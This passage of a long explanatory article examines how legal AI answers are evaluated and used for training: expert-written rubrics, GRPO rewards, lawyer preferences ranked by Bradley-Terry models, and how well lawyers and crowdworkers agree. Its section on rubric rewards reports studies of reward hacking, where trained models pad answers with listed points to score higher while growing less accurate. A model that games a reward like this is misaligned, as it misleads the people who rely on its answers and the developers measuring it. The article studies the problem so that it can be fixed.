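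Every question then went through three rounds of annotation, each by a different legal expert. The experts were legal practitioners or doctoral students, and all had passed China's national legal qualification exam. They drafted candidate rubrics independently, then reviewed and merged them. This should leave fewer criteria missing, because one expert may think of a point that another forgets.

Chen and colleagues also tested the rubrics on answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or the scores barely differed, they treated the rubric as suspect. A coding assistant given legal research instructions helped repair vague criteria, and experts confirmed the changes. The researchers then dropped questions that still failed to separate the models, leaving 649 of the original 872. This is a sensible way to find badly written criteria, but it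 assumes that the larger model gave the better answer. The procedure could have spoiled or removed a good rubric where the smaller model was right.

Even these rubrics don't always follow their drafting guidelines. In one published example, a model had to rank three claims on the same car: a repairer's lien, a registered mortgage and a later pledge. It got the order right and earned 26 points, but it earned nothing on a criterion that required it both to cite Article 456 of the Civil Code and to state that a lien comes first. It had stated the rule without citing the article. Under the guidelines, the citation and the rule should have been separate criteria.

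Chen and colleagues' model grader agreed with three legal experts on 79.36% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. PRBench's two experts happened to have the same kappa, but that figure measures agreement between people rather than between a model and people.

LexRubric's separate dimensions help distinguish legal quality from legal risk. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall score, 75.2%, but scored only 42.6% on ethics and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.2% overall and 72.7% on ethics and safety. A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose Kimi K2.6, the model more likely to give unsafe, misleading or overconfident advice.

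### Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, is easiest where software can check the result, as with code or arithmetic. Software cannot check most legal advice this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without such a check.

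In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to one question and the grader scores each of them. Training then adjusts the model according to how each answer compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If the four replies to the tenant form a group, their average score is 0.40. The careful reply gets an advantage of about +1.1. The thorough reply with the false promise gets +0.5, so training encourages it. The reply that only tells him the law varies gets zero, and the bare false promise gets −1.6.

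Some researchers use a formula that also credits an answer for each fault it avoids and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Under this formula the thorough reply would score 25/34, or 0.74, instead of 0.64. The change shifts and rescales every score for the same question in the same way, so the advantages do not change.

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried rubric rewards on Chinese legal tasks. They noticed that answers of different quality often get the same rubric score, which leaves GRPO no difference to learn from. They therefore used the scores to build pairs of better and worse answers, trained reward models on the pairs, and used those models in GRPO. They report gains in style, reasoning, and coverage of facts and law.

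How useful those gains are depends on the definitions behind them. Cai and colleagues measure style by how closely an answer resembles Chinese court documents in features such as vocabulary and sentence length. That may suit a draft judgment, but a tenant would probably be worse off with an answer that reads like a court document.

### Scoring well by listing points

The best evidence on how rubric rewards fail comes from medicine and science. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes by the grader from flaws in the rubric.

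To measure the grader's mistakes, the researchers took the criteria it newly credited a model with meeting and calculated the share of these credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, but with a stronger grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one, which is a good reason for lawyers to write each part as a separate criterion.

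A better grader solved only part of the problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, judge models using the rubrics preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judge models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

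Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics, which were machine-written, rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. The split was less extreme in HealthBench, which physicians wrote, at 76.1% to 22.5%. The New Hampshire rubric has only two negative criteria, which suggests that lawyers may also find it easier to list what an answer should contain than the ways it could go wrong.

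*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes worse answers to the practice of adding up rubric points. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, and its score for covering the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether the key decision was right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference to the score on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main cause.

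To fix this, the researchers group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it. In the rent example, the lawyer could group the points about location and the lawsuit with the ban on false promises. This group would be worth 10 + 8 + 9 = 27, and a second group, covering the written request and legal help, would be worth 7. The thorough reply with the false promise would then fall from 0.64 to 7/34, or 0.21. That is below the replies' new average of 0.25, so training would discourage it. But the reply that only tells him the law varies would fall to zero, which seems harsh when it is at least true.

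In the medical experiment, combining grouping with explicit failure conditions raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Neither study tested legal questions, and both used models as judges. The damage also varied by subject. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model. Legal advice is probably closer to medicine, because one mistake about whether to pay the rent can outweigh a page of sound advice.

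*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts criteria from PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, into four types and treats each differently. The types are core requirements, optional bonuses, penalties, and conditions that determine whether another criterion applies. For example, a developer could use a condition to check a model's advice to a tenant about countersuing only if the tenant lives in New York.

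### Good points and new law that the author didn't foresee

A rubric gives no credit for a good point its author didn't think of, and can even penalize one. The New Hampshire rubric classes any mention of suppressing evidence as critically detrimental, presumably because its author wanted a focused argument for dismissal. But it also gives 6 points for noticing that the search may have been illegal, and another defence lawyer might well want to mention suppression when raising that point. It gives another 8 points for predicting that the charge will probably fail, so a less optimistic lawyer would lose them.

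A lawyer comparing two whole answers, as in *JudgmentBench*, can give credit for an unexpected argument, while someone using a rubric has to change the rubric first. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the criteria during training, using the model's own answers. In law, a developer using this method would end up with criteria that no lawyer had approved unless somebody reviewed the changes.

The law may also change after lawyers write the rubric. If New Hampshire's legislature removed the knowing intent requirement, the rubric would still give 8 points for stating it, and an up-to-date answer would lose them. The rule that each criterion must be self-contained makes this harder to notice, because the grader compares the answer with the criterion and doesn't look up the law. A model trained with the rubric would learn the old rule. A developer could record the authority and date behind each criterion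 and search for those that a new statute or judgment might affect, but a lawyer would still have to read the new law and decide what to change.

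## Lawyers choosing between two answers

A lawyer who chooses between two answers doesn't have to draft criteria. But the developer learns only which answer she preferred, and has to combine many such choices to rank the answers.

### From choices to scores

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then:

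P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so a one-point lead always means a 73% chance and a two-point lead means 88%.

Suppose eleven housing lawyers each compare two of three replies to the tenant who wants to stop paying rent. The three are the careful answer, the bare statement that the law varies, and the false promise that he can't lose his home.

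| Pair | Lawyers' choices | Probability under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reply against "it depends" | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| "It depends" against false promise | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Careful reply against false promise | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make these choices most probable. If the scores must add up to zero, they are +0.69 for the careful reply, 0 for "it depends" and −0.69 for the false promise. Since exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(−0.69) about 0.5, the careful reply beats the false promise with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%.

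Real choices rarely fit this neatly. If the last pair had split 3 to 2, the scores would shrink to +0.32, 0 and −0.32. The model would then give the careful reply a 65% chance of beating the false promise, although only 60% of the lawyers who saw that pair chose it. The estimate is higher because lawyers' choices in the other two pairs also suggest that the careful reply is stronger.

The scores are relative. If all three replies had been dangerous, the lawyers would still have had to choose, and the least dangerous would have scored highest. The model also assumes everyone is judging on one scale. If New York lawyers preferred one reply and English lawyers another, it would average their preferences into a ranking that might suit neither group.

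Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula. For each pair of answers, training reduces this penalty:

penalty = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the lawyer's choice one point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores her choice one point below. Training changes the model's weights more in the second case.

A reward model can learn any feature that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. In Huang and colleagues' Chinese legal pairs, strong closed models wrote more of the chosen answers, and mid-sized models appeared more often among the rejected ones. A reward model that recognised a strong model's style could therefore score fairly well on their test without learning much law.

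Some legal preference pairs come from rubric scores rather than from a lawyer's choice between two answers. Cai and colleagues built theirs this way, so a reward model trained on them has the same gaps as the rubric.

### Choosing against scoring in JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* compares lawyers' choices with rubric scores on the same legal tasks. Its authors work at Stanford, the expert-data vendor Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey supplied the rubrics and 30 tasks that reflect work at large US law firms. Sixteen tasks are transactional, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and fourteen concern litigation.

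To get answers whose order of quality they already knew, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels, instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task. A transactional attorney with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences between levels were realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

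Fifty-one practising lawyers took part. Eleven worked at two large US firms and volunteered their time, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their median experience was 10 years. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. She then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

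| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Preferences did better on every measure and took less than half the time. However, the lawyers seem far more reliable when judged by the 0.908 figure than by the 66.9% figure, even though both describe the same choices.

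The rank correlation is Spearman's, which compares two orderings. With three levels and no ties, it can take only four values. A task gets 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels have swapped places, −1 if the order is reversed, and −0.5 for either of the remaining orders. The average is therefore close to 1 if most tasks come out in the right order, even if the levels' scores differ only slightly.

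The researchers also pooled the lawyers' choices with a Bradley-Terry model before calculating the correlation. Each pair of levels in each task had 17 choices on average. If every choice had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. A developer can therefore get a good ranking by pooling the choices of 17 lawyers, but should expect a single lawyer to go against the intended order about one time in three.

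Pooling several lawyers' judgments helps less when they score answers with a rubric than when they choose between two answers. As more lawyers apply a rubric, their average score converges on the ranking that the rubric produces, which may not be the intended one. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Removing the deductions for faults made little difference to the lawyers' results.

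The researchers checked 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. This makes it less likely that the result arose because the rubrics measured something else. The study can't rule out that other rubrics would have done better.

### Length, disagreement and seniority

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer answer came from the higher level. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did.

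The lawyers evidently didn't do that, but length may still have influenced them. To test this, the researchers rewrote the lower-level answer in some pairs to make it longer than the "excellent" one. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 choices between the answers in these pairs. They preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

The researchers split the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q). They assumed that being longer had helped the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

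- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the "excellent" answer would win 57% of the time, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage unrelated to length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

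Lawyers who prefer longer answers aren't necessarily biased toward length, because a longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. Rewriting an answer to a word target may also change more than its length. In the original pairs, the lawyers weren't clearly more likely to prefer the longer answer when the gap in length was bigger.

However, the speed of the choices is suspicious. In half of the original comparisons, the answers differed by roughly 600 words or more, which would take most people at least two minutes to read. Lawyers had already seen the answers by their second or third comparison, which saved some time, but many of these choices probably still came from skimming. The instructions allowed lawyers to skim the longer source documents.

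Lawyers also often disagreed with one another. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of her peers in 66.2% of cases, and two lawyers picked the same quality level 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer had independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, two would agree about 56% of the time, so there is little sign of a shared standard beyond a general preference for the higher level. These figures probably understate how often lawyers would agree on identical answers, because the lawyers usually saw different versions.

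Experience didn't help lawyers recover the intended order. Those with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The advantage of choosing over scoring was 18.7 percentage points in the first group and 5.0 in the second. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so these differences could be due to chance. Senior lawyers may also have different standards of quality from those in the prompt, such as valuing short answers more. If so, a developer that dropped them for being inaccurate would lose the expertise it hired them for.

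### Model graders and the value of the lawyers' time

All eight model graders in *JudgmentBench* also recovered the intended order better when choosing between two answers than when scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. This doesn't make it a better judge of legal work, because the intended order comes from a prompt to another Claude model, and a grader that always picked the longer answer would have matched that order even more often.

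Agreement with the lawyers is a more useful test. When GPT-5.4 chose between answers, its task rankings had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' rankings, compared with 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Surface features such as word count and the number of headings predicted the smaller model's choices better than they predicted those of the lawyers or GPT-5.4, so some of its agreement with the lawyers may come from a shared preference for these features.

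*JudgmentBench* valued the lawyers' 242 hours at $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for the law-firm volunteers and $125 for the lawyers from Snorkel AI. Snorkel AI's page about the study gives roughly $242,000, the total if every hour is valued at $1,000. Both figures are estimates of what the time was worth, not money spent. The lower one implies that the volunteers contributed only about 21 of the hours, so the results mostly reflect the lawyers Snorkel AI recruited.

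The researchers studied how well lawyers can rank answers. They did not train a model on either kind of judgment, so they did not test whether a chatbot trained on the preferences would give better advice than one trained on the rubrics.

### Comparing models with human professionals

Lawyers can also compare a model's answer with another person's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, used this method for work products such as memos and spreadsheets. Experts in each occupation wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. Other experts then received the request and reference files and ranked unlabelled products from people and models. They needed at least four years' experience in the occupation. One legal contributor had been a partner at several large US firms.

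Across all occupations, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the human's or better. It was especially strong on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate. A single preference combines these qualities, so a better-formatted memo can beat a more accurate one. GDPval's public leaderboard reports the win rate both with and without ties, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, so a quoted result could be either.

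Patwardhan and colleagues chart win rates by occupation, but the win rate for lawyers can't support a strong conclusion. The set that experts graded has only five tasks per occupation. Each model tried each task three times, and three people graded every attempt, which makes 45 comparisons per model. If these were independent, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% would be about 15 percentage points either way. The actual margin is larger because all 45 comparisons depend on the same five tasks.

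The GDPval comparisons took over an hour each on average, much longer than those in *JudgmentBench*. The experts had files to open and longer work to read. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so they aren't directly comparable with the 55.3% in *JudgmentBench*, where ties were impossible.

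*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of human experts to judge GDPval tasks. In a check on 32 comparisons involving the model GLM 5.2, Gemini and human experts agreed on 23, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, and the check has no separate result for law.

Better evidence on law comes from teaching. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had sixteen US contracts professors write short answers to questions typical of first-year students. They then made 2,918 choices between anonymous answers, picking the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time, and every professor favoured the models overall. The two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, date from 2025.

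This study also shows how the Bradley-Terry model can change a ranking. NotebookLM matched or beat every professor by simple win rate, but once the model had pooled all the comparisons, the best professor ranked second, behind Gemini and ahead of NotebookLM.

Longer answers won more often here too. But the models won more often than length and six other features of the writing predicted, which suggests that content also mattered. Salinas and colleagues did not reverse the lengths as *JudgmentBench* did, so their check is weaker. Less is also at stake in short answers for students than in advice to a tenant about whether to pay his rent.

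### Choosing by legal risk

All of these studies measure the quality of legal work. No published preference dataset appears to record lawyers' judgments of which of two answers carries more legal risk, whether because the answer helps a user break the law, exposes someone to a lawsuit over its text, or misleads a person who relies on it.

In GDPval, a second group of experts rated how serious GPT-5's failures were in cases where the human's work had been preferred. They called about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes recommending fraud. But these ratings cover all 44 occupations, and the experts rated one failure at a time. The contracts professors flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning.

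*Thomson* (2026) describes blind comparisons between Thomson Reuters' model and its competitors. The evaluators wrote prompts from their daily work and chose the answer they preferred overall. The criteria included legal soundness. This criterion is more closely related to risk, since unsound advice is dangerous to follow, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ranks answers first by whether they handle refusal properly, then by faithfulness, correctness and completeness. The two answers differ on refusal in 957 of its 1,220 main pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to prefer an answer that admits ignorance to one that confidently makes something up. That would reduce one kind of bad advice, but the model wouldn't learn that a mistake about eviction is worse than one about a filing fee.

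*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) provides pairwise preferences from several attorneys on tasks that include civil legal aid, the field closest to the tenant's problem. Guha treats disagreement between attorneys as legitimate and proposes ranking the models separately for each attorney. This would preserve the views of a senior lawyer who would be outvoted if the preferences were pooled. The attorneys are still judging which response is better.

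The wording of the question could change which reply is judged better. Suppose a lawyer compares the reply that only tells the tenant the law varies with the thorough one that falsely promises he can't lose his home. She might choose the thorough reply as better work for its advice on written notice and legal help, but she would probably also choose it if asked which is more likely to get him evicted. A developer that recorded only her first choice would train the model towards the riskier answer. Asking the second question would take little extra time, since she has already read both replies.

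## Whether lawyers judge differently from crowdworkers, and whether they agree with each other

A developer could save money by asking crowdworkers instead of lawyers which answer is more likely to get a tenant evicted, if the crowdworkers would choose much as lawyers do. It could test this by having both groups rate the same answers for the same kind of legal risk. Each answer would need ratings from at least two lawyers, because lawyers may disagree with each other as much as they disagree with crowdworkers.

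A limited search found no study in which lawyers and crowdworkers rated the same model outputs for legal risk, though one may exist. In the closest comparisons, the two groups answered other questions, such as which concepts appear in a court decision or whether a court would enforce a hidden fee. Their answers are only indirect evidence of how they would judge a chatbot's advice.

### Labelling a court's decisions

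In *Detecting Large Concept Extensions for Conceptual Analysis*, Chartrand, Cheung and Bouguessa (2017) tested software that finds a concept in a text even where no word names it. To check the software, they asked legal experts and crowdworkers from the platform CrowdFlower to read paragraphs from French-language decisions of the Quebec Court of Appeal. The readers wrote down the concepts they thought a paragraph expressed, then rated whether particular concepts were present or absent. Both groups rated 62 of the same combinations of concept and paragraph.

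| | Experts: present | Experts: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers: present | 32 | 2 |
| Crowdworkers: absent | 24 | 4 |

The crowdworkers and experts agreed on 36 of the 62 concepts, or 58%. Because the experts marked most concepts "present", Chartrand and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which was 0.30. Cohen's kappa for the same counts would be about 0.09. In almost all the disagreements, the crowdworkers marked a concept absent and the experts marked it present. In total, the crowdworkers marked 28 concepts absent and the experts marked 6.

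Of the single-word concepts crowdworkers wrote down, 35% appeared in the paragraph, compared with 10% for the experts, so the crowdworkers may have been looking for words and the experts for ideas. Someone who looks for words might not see that a chatbot's answer about a damp flat concerns the warranty of habitability unless the answer uses that phrase.

However, the groups did slightly different tasks. The experts had only two options, and the researchers told them to mark a concept absent only if it definitely was, which could explain part of the gap. The crowdworkers had a four-point scale on which only the lowest point counted as absent. That should have made them mark concepts absent less often, so the gap might also be larger than it looks. Chartrand and colleagues didn't measure how well the experts agreed with one another, so it is impossible to say whether the crowdworkers differed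 from the experts more than the experts differed among themselves.

### Lies and fine print

A comparison from contract law is closer to legal risk. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) gave respondents cases in which a seller lies to get a sale and the consumer signs a contract that contradicts the lie without reading it. Lay respondents, unlike legally trained ones, thought that the consumer had consented and that courts would enforce the contract as written.

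*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes a scenario that was presented to lawyers and laypeople in the same words. A seller promises that there is no fee, but the consumer later discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment, which only the fine print authorises. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Laypeople saw more consent than lawyers did and thought enforcement more likely, but the groups didn't clearly differ on fairness. Both rated enforceability highest and fairness lowest, so they differed in degree.

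Arbel reports a lay sample of 56 people but describes the legally trained group inconsistently, in one place as people from Harvard and Yale law schools and in another as 92 clerks in California courts. Neither description fits practising consumer lawyers very well.

If a chatbot told this consumer that he must pay because he had signed the contract, many crowdworkers would probably find nothing wrong with the advice. Hiring more of them wouldn't help much, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

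Model graders may share the lay view. Arbel gave the scenario to eight language models and instructed them to play ordinary members of the public. Five gave ratings closer to those of the laypeople, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. With only eight models, a five-to-three split could easily be chance, and the instruction moved most of them towards the lay view. Still, a developer that replaces crowdworkers with a model grader should check how the model rates cases involving fine print.

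### Reactions to advice

*Objection Overruled!* measured how laypeople respond to legal advice, but not how lawyers would rate the same advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

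| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who didn't know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 50 people who knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78 others who didn't know the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference for ChatGPT was statistically significant only when participants didn't know who had written the advice, and it never exceeded half a point. When a further 110 laypeople tried to identify the source, they did only slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's text as more likely to have been written by a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

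The researchers suggest that people may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because they mistook complexity for quality, since those answers were harder to read by a standard readability formula. Length can't explain the preference, because ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170.

One question came from a homeowner whose council had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. ChatGPT advised him to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the house is listed or in a protected area. ChatGPT's answer sounds cautious and responsible, so a reader who doesn't know this rule has no reason to doubt it.

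But nobody checked the accuracy of the 36 answers, so the participants may have been right to prefer ChatGPT's overall. The contracts professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues also preferred models' answers to those of their colleagues, so laypeople who prefer a model's answer to a lawyer's aren't necessarily ignorant.

Outside experiments, laypeople may not be checking the law at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines how Reddit users verify AI-generated legal advice. It counts 382 instances in which members of technology-oriented communities questioned whether a post was authentic, often because they suspected AI-generated text or hidden advertising. Such suspicion may distract them from whether the advice is legally correct. Paid annotators, unlike these users, have instructions, but a crowdworker asked to decide whether an answer is "trustworthy" might well judge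 it by its tone.

### What laypeople know and notice

Ignorance of the law may be one cause of the gap, but the survey evidence is narrow. In *What Do Consumers Understand About Predispute Arbitration Agreements?*, Sommers surveyed 1,071 US adults about clauses that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Over 97% had opened an account with a company that requires this, but most didn't know they had agreed to it, according to the abstract published by the consumer group Public Citizen. This shows that people don't know their own contracts, which isn't quite the same as not knowing the law. Still, a crowdworker who has never noticed an arbitration clause would be unlikely to notice that an answer about suing a phone company fails to mention one.

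Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that informing laypeople about consumer protection law changed their views of fine-print fraud but didn't fully cancel the effect of the fine print. A developer could give crowdworkers a page of housing law before they rate answers about rent, but the crowdworkers might still judge differently from housing lawyers.

Legal training also seems to affect which facts people notice. In an experiment for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law majors and eight undergraduates without legal training each studied a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory as if asking a legal assistant whether the plaintiff would win. Their accounts were of similar length, but the law majors included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%. If the same holds for reading a chatbot's answer, a crowdworker is more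 likely than a lawyer to overlook that the chatbot never asked where a tenant lives. However, the sample was very small, and the students were recounting a case rather than rating advice.

### How often lawyers agree

On some legal questions, lawyers also disagree with one another a great deal.

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used 100 English tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful towards women or immigrants. Three experts read the relevant laws of Greece, Italy and the UK and judged whether each tweet was prosecutable in each country.

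| Law | Lowest and highest kappa between two experts | All three said prosecutable | Two did | One did | None did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.12 to 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.31 to 0.59 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 0.30 to 0.61 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

All three experts cleared about half of the tweets under Greek law and nearly 60% under the other two. This doesn't contradict the crowdworkers' judgments, since a tweet can be hateful without being a crime, but a developer that used the crowd's label as a stand-in for illegality would often be wrong.

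The two annotators who agreed most were a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. A doctoral candidate in criminal law agreed less with each of them. The candidate may have been wrong more often, or may have noticed difficulties that the others missed, and kappa can't show which.

Much of the disagreement concerned whether a tweet could incite violence, which is hard to judge without context. Two experts thought that "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border, and judged it prosecutable. Korre and colleagues conclude that the guidelines should have specified whether to consider such context. They also cite a German dataset by Zufall and colleagues (2022), whose annotators agreed more on elements of the offence, such as whom a post targeted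 and what it did (kappas of 0.52 to 0.70), than on whether the post was punishable (0.33 to 0.43).

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, found a similar kappa on a question about French law. French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Two of the researchers, both with training in French civil law, judged whether this had happened in 1,015 passage-article pairs. One said yes to 50% of the pairs and the other to 67%. They agreed on 66.6%, compared with the 50% expected by chance at those rates, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

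The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, keeping only those for which OpenAI's o3, told to say no when in doubt, answered that the court had applied the article. On a control sample of 100 pairs for which o3 had answered no, one annotator said no to all 100 and the other to 98. The same two lawyers thus agreed on two-thirds of the difficult pairs and 98% of the control pairs, so agreement rates for lawyers should be reported along with how hard the questions were.

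Lawyers can also agree about which answers are better while disagreeing about how good they are. For *LEXam* (2025), three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49, and they typically differed by about two points. When one examiner is consistently harsher than the others, kappa falls but correlation doesn't. A developer that only wants to rank models can tolerate a harsh examiner as long as she grades every model, but if it refuses to release any model that scores below 6, her harshness could decide whether a model is released.

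High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), legal practitioners looked for issues in contracts. Senior lawyers agreed least, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency across raters) of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for junior lawyers and a perfect 1 for staff at legal outsourcing companies. The outsourced staff may have been working from similar checklists, in which case they would all have missed anything those checklists left out. Cronbach's alpha tends to rise with the number of raters, and it was 0.92 for all the groups together, so these figures can't be compared with the kappas above.

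Training doesn't reliably produce agreement. The annotators for *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) still agreed relatively little after extensive training and discussion.

### Mistakes, missing facts and unsettled law

Two lawyers may disagree because one has made a mistake, because they lack a fact that would settle the question, or because the law allows more than one answer. A developer should correct the mistake and supply the fact, but shouldn't try to eliminate real legal uncertainty.

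Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tried to separate these causes. Two experts in international human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They predicted whether the court had found a violation of each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant relied on, and highlighted the words that supported each prediction. The average kappa between their highlights was 0.24 across 76 case-article pairs. This is a strict test, because two lawyers who highlight different sentences about the same beating count as disagreeing.

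With the experts' help, the researchers listed possible causes, including careless annotation, personal opinion, confusing accounts of the facts, missing information about the applicant's claims, changes in the law, and rules that support several interpretations. They couldn't observe most of these directly, so for each one they compared kappa in cases with and without a feature that might indicate it.

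| Feature of the case | Kappa without it | Kappa with it |
|---|---|---|
| Court's database omits the claim, usually because it is a secondary one | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Claim concerns Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Judges split when deciding the case | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The experts attributed the low agreement in the first two rows to information the researchers had left out. They wanted to know whether a claim was the applicant's main one, and which of the many parts of Article 6 it concerned. Agreement also tended to be lower when the account of the facts was longer. In these cases, a better task description might have removed some of the disagreement.

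Xu and colleagues expected the experts to agree less on cases where the judges had split, since a split could mean the law was uncertain, but the experts agreed more. They suggest that the law may have settled since the judgments. Judges who disagree about the outcome may also still agree about which facts matter, and the study compared only the choice of facts. The study gives good evidence that missing information lowers agreement, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement reflects real legal uncertainty.

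A developer could learn more by returning disputed answers to the lawyers. Suppose two of them disagree about whether a chatbot was right to tell a tenant that he may withhold rent. If one was thinking of New York and the other of England, adding the tenant's location to the question should end the dispute. If one misread the statute, she will probably admit it when shown the text. The developer has reason to think that the law itself is unsettled only if the lawyers still disagree, for example about whether a broken lift makes a flat uninhabitable, and each can cite a decision in her favour.

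### What a majority vote can fix

The usual way to deal with mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority view. Suppose each lawyer has a 0.67 probability of being right about whether an answer misstates the law, and the lawyers' errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 = 0.745

For five lawyers, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

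0.67⁵ + 5 × 0.67⁴ × 0.33 + 10 × 0.67³ × 0.33² = 0.795

| Lawyers voting | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% |
| 3 | 74.5% |
| 5 | 79.5% |
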